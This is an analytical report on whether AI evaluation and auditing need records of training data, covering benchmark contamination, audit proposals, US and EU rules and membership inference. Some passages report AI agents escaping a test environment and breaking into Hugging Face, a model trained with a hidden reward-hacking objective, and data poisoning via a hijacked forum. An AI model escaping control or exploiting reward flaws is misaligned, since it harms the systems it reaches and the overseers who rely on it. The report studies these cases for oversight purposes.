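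## Does a trustworthy test score require knowing the training data?

The first of the five premises is that trustworthy evaluation needs records of data. This clearly holds for the test itself, since a hospital can't rely on a test of medical AI without knowing who decided which answers were right. For training data, the argument is that a score means little if the model saw the questions during training.

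*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman et al., 2024) defines train-test overlap as the extent to which test data appears in the training data. Overlap arises when crawlers gathering training data copy tests that researchers have posted online, or when tests reuse public text, such as Wikipedia articles, that developers train on anyway. It can also arise when a company keeps the questions an evaluator sends to a model on its servers and trains later models on them.

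Suppose a medical test has 1,000 questions and the model saw 200 of them in training. It gets 95% of those right, which is 190, and 60% of the other 800, which is 480. Its score is 67%, although its accuracy on new questions is 60%. If s is the share of questions the model has seen, the inflation is

s × (accuracy on seen questions − accuracy on new questions)

which here is 0.2 × 35, or 7 percentage points. A rival model with no overlap and a score of 65% would rank lower despite being better at new questions.

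An evaluator who knew which 200 questions the model had seen could leave them out and report 60%. The evaluator would need a list of question numbers, but not information about who wrote the pages. This approach also assumes that the 200 are no easier than the rest, which may be wrong. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easier competitive programming problems were more likely to have a closely related problem in the training data. If that is true of this test, the remaining 800 questions are harder than the full test, and 60% slightly understates the model's ability.

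### Searching for copies

Developers usually look for overlap by searching for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. OpenAI used sequences of 13 for GPT-3. For example, a test might include the question "A patient on warfarin starts taking ciprofloxacin. Which blood test should the nurse check within a week?" It has 17 words and therefore five sequences of 13. A web page with an exact copy would match all five. But all five include the word "blood", so a page with "lab test" instead of "blood test" would match none of them, and neither would a Polish translation.

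Searching for shorter word sequences catches more paraphrases but also more stock phrases. In the Pile, a large public collection of text, Zhang and colleagues found the opening "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list", which is typical of the US law school admission test. This match suggests that the Pile contains such exams, but not that it contains the question an evaluator will ask. Deleting every copy of a question may not be enough either. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, and synthetic data from models that had learned the answer can remain.

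Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much the usual searches miss. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the non-profit Ai2, publishes its training data. Software converted each test question and training passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. For two programming tests, an AI judge then checked, in samples of the closest matches, whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data.

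Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one such match, as did 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and the training data had the same exercise in Chinese. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran developers' published filters on the matches, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces matches or 0.3% of the MBPP matches.

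Only some of these matches are leaked questions. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but shared an underlying algorithm. For example, an MBPP problem about counting zeros and ones in a string was matched with a general exercise on finding the part of a list with the largest sum. A student who learned the exercise and recognised it in the problem would deserve the marks. Only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs and a fifth of the MBPP pairs were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language.

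Exact copies of test questions can also get into training data. Ai2 had reported Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but the model's post-training data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions. Outsiders could find the error, which Ai2 has since fixed, only because the data was public.

### What developers report

Zhang and colleagues checked the documentation of 30 developers' main models as of September 2024. Nine developers gave enough information for readers to judge the overlap between training data and public tests. Four of these had open training data, and the other five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and the start-up Writer) had published an analysis or described their filtering. The remaining 21, including Anthropic, Google and xAI, reported scores on public tests without adequate information about overlap. This standard was lenient, because Zhang and colleagues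 did not judge whether a developer's method was any good. Three of the nine met it only after the researchers contacted them.

Documentation from 2025 is more detailed in places. Anthropic published no analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but described three kinds of text matching for Claude Opus 4.5, including a search for shared sequences of 20 tokens. Google mentioned a search by meaning for Gemini 2.5 but did not explain it. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases from 2020 to 2025 and found that every method a developer named was a form of text matching. They also report that newer releases often omit the subject or refer readers to older documents.

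A description of a training data filter doesn't show how much test data got past it. Zhang and colleagues were willing to treat filtering as implying zero overlap with the test data. That now looks too generous, because a reconstruction of the Opus 4.5 filter removed less than 1% of the matches that Spiesberger and colleagues had found.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One task required a parameter that its description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which release had introduced the parameter.

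OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID number. OpenAI could have searched GPT-5.2's training data, but the evidence it published came from the models' answers. Such methods can catch a model that remembers a lot, but that doesn't settle how far outsiders can rely on them.

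The test also had a fault that no training record would have revealed. Engineers reviewed 138 of its 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious problems in 59.4% of those. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. Ganhotra (2026) therefore argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every ranking of coding models should come with an audit trail that includes checks for leaked answers, audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. This list covers the test and its overlap with the training data, but not who wrote that data or on what terms.

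### How much overlap raises scores

The simplest experiment is to train one model with the test and another without it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 clean examples. They trained a second copy on 10,000 clean examples plus six tests, mostly in mathematics, each repeated three times. The second copy's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the first.

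Having seen the questions did not guarantee the right answers. On the 2025 questions from AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the score rose only from 22% to 40%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. Seeing the questions was therefore an effective substitute for some training data, but training on much more clean data worked better.

Real overlap is usually less concentrated, so Spiesberger and colleagues tried to reproduce a natural amount. They estimated that, for a given MBPP problem, 40% of the closest 0.1% of training items were true matches, or 4 in every 10,000 items. They then made four rewritten versions of each of 125 murder mysteries from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. These 500 stories replaced 5% of a set of 10,000 training examples. They kept another 125 mysteries out of training.

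| Model | Gain on mysteries with rewritten versions in training | Gain on the other mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The gains are measured after ten passes through the data, against models trained only on the clean examples. They are probably larger than most real tests would show. Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural matches for MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so they borrowed the rate from much more common programming exercises. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also came from the clean model getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

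Even so, the last column is a problem for the correction in the medical example. If the 200 seen questions also taught the model how this test works, its 60% on the other 800 may be inflated too. A model trained without the 200 might have scored 50% on those 800, and removing the 200 from the test would not reveal this.

Whether that matters depends on what the buyer wants to know. A model that has learned the test's style really will do better at the hospital if the hospital's cases closely resemble the test, but the hospital will expect too much if it treats the score as a sign of general medical reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a second test from the same field, because a gain on only one of the two suggests narrow learning. Their second test for the mysteries was too hard for Olmo 3, which scored close to guessing, so its lack of improvement there is weak evidence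 of narrow learning. For MBPP, training on related exercises also raised the score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, which looks more like ordinary learning.

### Who could see the FrontierMath answers

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI gathered from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI reported a record score for its o3 model. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the test.

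The terms of OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath came out in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role publicly. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems.

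Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Later results give little reason to think that OpenAI's models depend on leaked solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems from the hardest level, including five that OpenAI could not see. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the easier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other easier problems. At the hardest level, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant.

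A held-out set of this size can rule out only large effects. OpenAI lacked the solutions to 53 of the 290 easier problems. With scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 7.6 points, so only a gap of about 15 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

To settle this dispute, readers needed to know who had paid for the test, who could see the answers and what they had promised to do with them. The mathematicians needed the same facts before they agreed to take part. Nobody needed to know who had written OpenAI's training data to settle the dispute. The episode is therefore good evidence for the first premise for evaluation data, but it doesn't show that the premise holds for training data.

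### Questions that can't be in the training data

An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can choose questions that could not have been in it. Suppose the hospital's doctors write 1,000 new questions after a model's release, and the model gets 60% right. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the hospital can be confident that the 67% on the public test doesn't apply to its own questions. The hospital doesn't need any records from the developer, but it has to pay for the held-out test set itself.

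The approach has exposed inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues recall that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten CodeForces problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had initially reported no contamination.

A newly written test question can still cover published material. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author hadn't known about and that let the model skip much of the intended work. In medicine this would often be harmless, because a hospital wants a model to know the published literature. It is a bigger problem for a test meant to measure original reasoning.

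New questions also take a lot of work when experts have to grade the answers. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but never published. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that four AI systems attempted ten problems in the second round, and thirty referees assessed the 39 submissions. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid graders spending two days together at Harvard, and one organiser called the work "painful" and "thankless". Referees would have to repeat it for every new system. Once the organisers publish the problems, later models may train on them, so each round needs new problems, which makes scores hard to compare between rounds.

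Private tests are easier to reuse because the evaluator never publishes the questions. But an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's own servers has to send the questions there, and their secrecy then depends on the developer not keeping them. Keeping questions private also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Only twelve problems in the FrontierMath collection are public. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

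A hidden test can also become too easy. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that later that year GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on puzzles that ARC Prize keeps largely hidden, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Both scores are possible without a leak, but a test on which one model gets almost everything right can't measure a better one. The 37-point gap came from the testing software alone, so readers also need a record of which software was used.

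OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found less evidence of memorised answers, but the replacement lasted little longer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that leading models' scores on the new test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI then audited this test too. OpenAI also wants more tests like GDPval, for which specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. Vincent expects this kind of demand for experts, which arises because developers can't easily guarantee that public questions are new to their models.

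Testing AI systems on unsolved mathematics avoids the problem almost completely. Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No training data could contain a complete answer, because nobody had published one. The evaluators even give each system an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other systems solved none.

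This kind of test loses a question whenever someone publishes a solution, because a later model may have learned it. It also covers only mathematics that researchers can state in Lean, and a system may find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. Some programming tasks allow similar automatic checks, though the faulty ones in SWE-bench Verified show that these are hard to write. No program can check an answer about whether to stop a patient's medication in this way, so the hospital still needs doctors to judge it.

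### How much disclosure is enough

The information that evaluators need about the training data depends on the test:

| Test | What the evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Which questions, or close relatives of them, were in the training data |
| Private test | Whether the developer kept questions from earlier runs and trained on them |
| New questions | When the developer stopped collecting training data |
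| Open problems with computer-checked proofs | Nothing |

Even the public benchmark requires fairly little disclosure about the training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish several levels of disclosure. One is "membership access", in which someone submits a document and learns whether it is in the training data. Information about consent, licences, suppliers and data workers' pay belongs to a different level, the data supply chain. A developer could answer yes or no for each of the 1,000 medical questions without naming any websites.

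The usual filters miss many paraphrases, so the developer would have to search by meaning as well as for exact matches, and explain what it counted as a match. A large company could manage this. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight processors to prepare part of Olmo 3's data for searching, and preparing all of it would have taken at most about a hundred times as much computing. An evaluator with employee-like access could run the search inside the company and publish only the number of matches.

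Some provenance records would make it easier to search training data for test material. If a developer records that it trained on the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified, and when it copied them, an evaluator knows where to look. But the search compares texts, so it would work just as well without authors' names or licences. The need for valid scores therefore gives developers a reason to keep their training data searchable, and perhaps to record its sources and dates, but not to find out who wrote it or what they agreed to.

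A search tool built for test questions could still help contributors, because it would work the same way on a forum post. The nurse could paste in the warning about the drug interaction and learn whether the model had trained on it. But valid testing doesn't require the developer to give anyone except evaluators access to the tool, and even after finding a match, the nurse wouldn't know how the developer got the post or on what terms.

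## Will auditors examine training data?

An auditor who can see a company's training data will examine it only if that is part of the job. The argument's second premise is that those who demand audits will ask about training data. So far, most have asked about catastrophes, security and misuse.

### The scope of a frontier audit

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal for auditing leading developers. It asks auditors to cover at least four categories of risk:

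- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud;
- unintended behaviour, such as a system that permanently deletes important files;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of customers' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or self-harm that it encourages.

None of these covers training on people's work without their permission. Information security comes closest, but it is about keeping outsiders away from what the company holds, so it would cover a leak of users' conversations but not the crawl that collected the nurse's post. Writers' loss of income is closer to the economic changes that Brundage and colleagues call structural risks and leave off their list. They don't object to audits of such risks, and they say someone could accept the rest of their proposal with a different scope.

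They also compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. The only entries the list didn't cover were those that didn't involve the most advanced general-purpose systems and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. Copying one forum post would hardly count as very significant harm, although copying millions might.

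An audit could still cover training data if the developer makes claims about it or has to follow rules on it. Brundage and colleagues explain in an appendix that auditors check a company against its own policies, the law or good industry practice, rather than setting standards themselves. Checking a company's claims is of little use if it claims almost nothing, so the proposal also favours transparency rules that would give auditors something to check.

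If a developer says only that it used "publicly available data", an auditor could confirm this without helping the nurse. If a law or a customer's contract required the developer to state what permission it had for each source, an auditor could check those statements. The proposal would have to cover more than safety and security claims, but this would not require a new profession. It already lists law and accounting firms among the possible auditors, and both are used to reading licences and contracts.

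### What an auditor gets to see

The four levels of audit in the proposal differ in how much the auditor may see. The costs are the loose estimates of Brundage and colleagues:

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | Access to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | The company's own statements about training |
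| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also the probabilities behind its outputs, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | None named |
| High | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Yes, by the proposal's definition of full access |
| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Yes, named explicitly |

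The proposal recommends the limited level as a minimum and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could do everything the proposal currently recommends without seeing any training data. At the limited level, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements about training, with no evidence or verifier to support them.

Another appendix lists kinds of information that companies may give auditors, including "training data summaries". An auditor might learn from a summary that half the tokens came from web pages and a tenth from books, but would not learn how the developer got the books.

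The table of levels also mentions "cryptographic provenance", but for logs and computing records. An auditor could use these records to confirm that a company had not trained a dangerous model in secret. The records could be complete and accurate even if nobody at the company knew who wrote the training data.

The proposal does ask companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without the auditor's explicit consent. It also says auditors should consider planting marked text in their tests to detect a breach. These measures would help the doctor who writes questions for an auditor, at least if the auditor consults the doctor before consenting. But the promise is the only place where the proposal asks for consent, and it is meant to protect test scores, so it doesn't cover the people who wrote ordinary training data.

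### What governments are asking for

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord's voluntary commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

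*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these commitments mentions training data, and because the companies have less than a month to hire auditors, they will probably choose ones that already have a method for testing safety or security.

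The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require audits. LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee in July. A top OpenAI executive has endorsed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would also need a licensed verifier, who would judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months.

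The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. Copying a million books for training would not qualify, even though the bill's definition of property includes intangible property and the crimes include theft. The company copies the books before the model exists, and the bill covers only what the model does.

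The bill would nevertheless give auditors strong powers. The largest developers would have to give the verifier access to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. A verifier who suspected that a model had learned from its training data how to make a nerve agent could presumably demand to see the relevant part of that data. It would be hard to justify asking whether the nurse had agreed to the data's use, because that has little apparent connection to catastrophic risk. Developers would also publish a separate report with each new model, which would have to cover languages, intended uses and risk assessments, among other things, but would not have to cover training data.

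State laws on frontier AI have a similar focus. Brundage and colleagues found that, of their four categories, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fully covered information security, partly covered misuse and unintended behaviour, and left out emergent social harms. A separate California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training datasets but gives auditors no role.

The FRONTIER Act could also limit states' power to order audits of training data. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says the bill would stop states from adding obligations on "catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting". It is unclear whether "catastrophic-risk" applies to every item on that list. If it does, a state could still order such audits, but otherwise a developer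 could argue that the state had no power to do so.

The European Union is the exception, because its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open ones, to document the type and provenance of their training data and how they obtained and selected it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines. The Commission may therefore examine training data.

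However, the Act's preamble says that the Commission should check whether a developer has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training data, without assessing copyright compliance work by work. The Commission is also a regulator, not an independent auditor. The EU's code of practice covers outside evaluators in its chapter on safety and security, which is separate from its chapter on copyright. The EU's rules show that lawmakers can require checks on provenance. They are weaker evidence that demand for safety audits will lead to such checks, because the EU adopted the data rules in 2024, before most of that demand existed.

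### Safety reasons to look at training data

Safety auditors may still need to examine training data, regardless of what lawmakers require. One reason is data poisoning, in which an attacker tries to change a model's behavior by planting text for a crawler to collect. Brundage and colleagues call it an AI-specific security risk that a lead auditor must make sure someone covers.

For example, an attacker could take over the nurse's old forum after its owner stopped paying for the web address, and replace the warning about the drug interaction with dangerous advice. An auditor investigating the model's bad answers would want to know which site the text came from, when the crawler visited, and whether the text had changed since 2015. This is probably the best safety argument for provenance records, because the investigation requires the source, the dates and the processing steps. The auditor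 might also want to know who wrote the post, but would have no use for the licence or the nurse's consent.

Developers may also make safety claims about their training data, such as that they filtered out instructions for making biological weapons. An auditor could test such a claim by searching a sample of the data for material the filter missed. As when searching for leaked test questions, the auditor wouldn't need authors' names.

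The strongest experimental evidence comes from a model that Anthropic researchers trained in 2025 to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their flaws.

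Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model as an ordinary customer would, did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this result in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* as evidence that access matters.

The result is striking, but only one team worked without access to the training data and weights, and a different team might have succeeded. The experiment also can't separate the value of the data from that of the weights, because the successful teams had both. Searching the data was bound to be useful here, since the objective came from odd documents the researchers had planted in it. A real model could acquire a bad objective from the way its developer rewarded it, without any document describing that objective.

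The experiment is a good reason to let safety auditors read training data, but not to record who wrote it, because the teams were looking for what the documents said. The revealing documents were also not written by a member of the public whose work the developer had scraped.

### More queries in place of access

Companies resist giving auditors more access because they want to protect trade secrets and private information. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested whether an auditor could make up for limited access with more of another resource. They varied how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how much computing power the auditor had, and how much "data", which here means the number of queries the auditor can send to the model, not training data.

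In each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job and measured how well it did with different combinations of resources. The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a model approves 60% of loan applicants in one group and 45% in the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. An auditor who simply compared approval rates for 50 applicants from each group would estimate that gap with a standard error of about 10 points, compared with about 1 point for 5,000 from each group, so it is unsurprising that queries and computing power mattered more than access in this task. Goyal and colleagues used 1,650 small models with artificial data and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries per estimate.

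The second task was to detect a developer who sometimes cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the model's layers was decisive, and seeing the early layers helped most. The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one internal layer helped a lot, but seeing more added little. When the auditor's network had not been trained on the kind of lie being told, more access did not always help, but using a larger auditing network still did.

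Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another, so the auditor and the developer can negotiate over more than access. Their figures are minimum estimates of what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might get more from the same resources. The first two tasks also used models far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

Such trades may be sensible for safety, but they could make things worse for provenance. A developer might offer a million extra queries in return for keeping auditors out of its systems, and a fairness auditor might rightly accept. But no number of queries would show an auditor the contract under which the developer bought the forum's archive. Goyal and colleagues write that their method could be extended to documents and logs, which would be closer to what a provenance audit needs.

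### What auditors may ask and publish

Even after a serious incident, a developer can tightly control an investigation. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts many of the datasets discussed earlier. In the only external investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

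They add that the incident did not trigger California's reporting duty, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Under these conditions, an investigator who found a suspicious dataset would have no right to follow it up unless one of the agreed questions covered it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope of an audit as they learn more. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors can.

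Contributors may learn nothing from what auditors see. A company lets auditors read its secrets because they agree to keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues list "proprietary training data" alongside model weights among the assets that need this protection. They suggest that auditors could work at the company's offices or on computers it monitors. If an auditor working under these terms found the forum's archive in the training data, telling the nurse could breach the auditor's contract.

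People disagree about how much of an audit the public should see. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company's board the full report and the public a standardised summary of the audit's scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The auditor would confirm that the company's version is fair, and disagreements over what to remove would go to arbitration.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill goes further, requiring the company to publish the report itself as well as a summary. The company could black out trade secrets, among other things, but would have to describe and justify what it had removed. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review excessive redactions in the verifiers' reports on the largest developers, but contributors could not. Contributors also couldn't get the documents through a freedom of information request,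 because the bill exempts what the department receives under these rules. If a developer successfully claimed that its list of sources was a trade secret, the nurse would see only a note that the list had been removed.

A short public summary could also mislead readers about what the audit covered. Financial auditors have long struggled with what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", because the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when auditors promise much less. A hospital that reads "independently audited" might likewise assume that someone had checked where the training data came from. The proposal would have each report list what the audit left out and why, so auditors could easily say there that they had not examined the training data.

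If auditors did examine training data, they could publish a useful figure without revealing any sources. Suppose an auditor drew 1,000 documents at random from the data, looked for evidence of permission for each, and found it for 300. The published figure would be 30%, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Customers could use it to compare developers, and a developer that paid for its data could prove its advantage over one that didn't. The nurse still wouldn't know whether the forum post was in the data, and the figure would be accurate only if the developer had shown the auditor all the data.

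## Can a statement about training data be checked?

A developer might state that it never trained on the nurse's forum, or that it licensed every book it used. The argument's third premise is that outsiders can check such statements. What they can check depends partly on how much the developer discloses, and Shen and colleagues distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the developer provides | What an outsider can check |
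|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, sources, processing, whether there is personal or copyrighted material | Very little from the model alone, because the descriptions are so general |
| 1b: supply chain | How it got the data, licences, consent, vendors, workers' pay | Nothing from the model; someone who knows a statement is false has to complain |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no for each document someone submits | Whether the developer admits using that document; confirming the answer takes access to the data |
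| 2b: subset access | Samples, or the instructions for generating synthetic data | Whether the model finds the samples more predictable than similar unused text |
| 2c: full access | All the data | Anything a search can find, but not whether this really is all the data |

Contributors need membership access to find out about their own work, but Shen and colleagues found no law that requires it.

Showing that a developer used a particular source is much easier than showing that its list of sources is complete. One convincing match with an undisclosed book shows that the list is incomplete, but no number of failed searches can confirm that nothing is missing. Suppose an outsider has a perfect test, tries it on 1,000 random websites missing from the list, and finds no match. At 95% confidence, the developer could still have used up to 0.3% of the missing sites, or 300,000 if 100 million are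 missing. If the test detected only one in five used sites, the upper limit would be 1.5%.

Regulators may also fail to check statements that they could. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, and random samples in 1994 showed that 48% of products in the United States misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues report that the two responsible agencies nevertheless abandoned random sampling.

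### Has the model seen this text?

An outsider who can only query a model can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in its training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the text it learns from, so a low loss on the nurse's post is a hint that the post was in the training data. But a model also predicts clichés and stock phrases well in text it has never seen, so the test needs an estimate of what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the post.

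The strongest tests get this estimate from reference models. The tester trains many models similar to the target, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that about half of them have seen the post. The tester then measures the post's loss in every reference model and in the target, and calculates

Λ = p(loss | trained on the post) / p(loss | not trained on the post)

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in models trained on the post and 2.1 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 1.95, Λ is about 2.7, meaning that this loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the developer used the post as if it didn't. This is weak evidence that the developer used it.

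*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test on a far larger scale than any before it, with more than 4,000 reference models trained at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test's AUC is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unused one, so guessing gives 0.5. When models saw each text once and had the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Repetition made texts easier to detect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass through the data to 0.80 after ten.

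Even the highest-scoring results included many mistakes. Half of the texts in the pool had been in one model's training data, but 287 of the 1,000 that scored highest had not. Results for individual texts could also change when the same model was trained on the same data in a different order.

An outsider couldn't afford this test on a leading model. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each target, so testing a model that cost $50 million to train would cost $6.4 billion. Several papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 for cheaper tests that don't use reference models. However, those papers took their examples of unused text from after the model's training cutoff, so the tests may only have been distinguishing old text from new. When the used and unused texts come from the same period, these tests often barely beat guessing. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack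 on Large Language Models* (Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tests also often flag unused text as used.

Claims about fine-tuning data are likely easier to check. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, reports that membership inference is much more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. A fine-tuning set is small, and the model is trained on it last, often several times. The doctor's 50 test questions should therefore be easier to detect than the nurse's forum post.

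### How many accusations would be wrong

Suppose the owners of 10,000 works claim that a developer trained on them, but the developer used only 500. A test that detects 20% of used works would correctly flag 100 and miss 400. If it also wrongly flags 1% of unused works, it would flag 95 of the other 9,500, so almost half of the flagged works would be ones the developer hadn't used.

In general, if a share π of the works were used, and the test flags a share t of the used works and a share f of the unused ones, the share of flags that are correct is

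πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The same test is much more convincing when there is already good reason for suspicion:

| Works used, out of 10,000 | Used works found | Unused works flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 1% | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 500 | 20% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10 | 91% |
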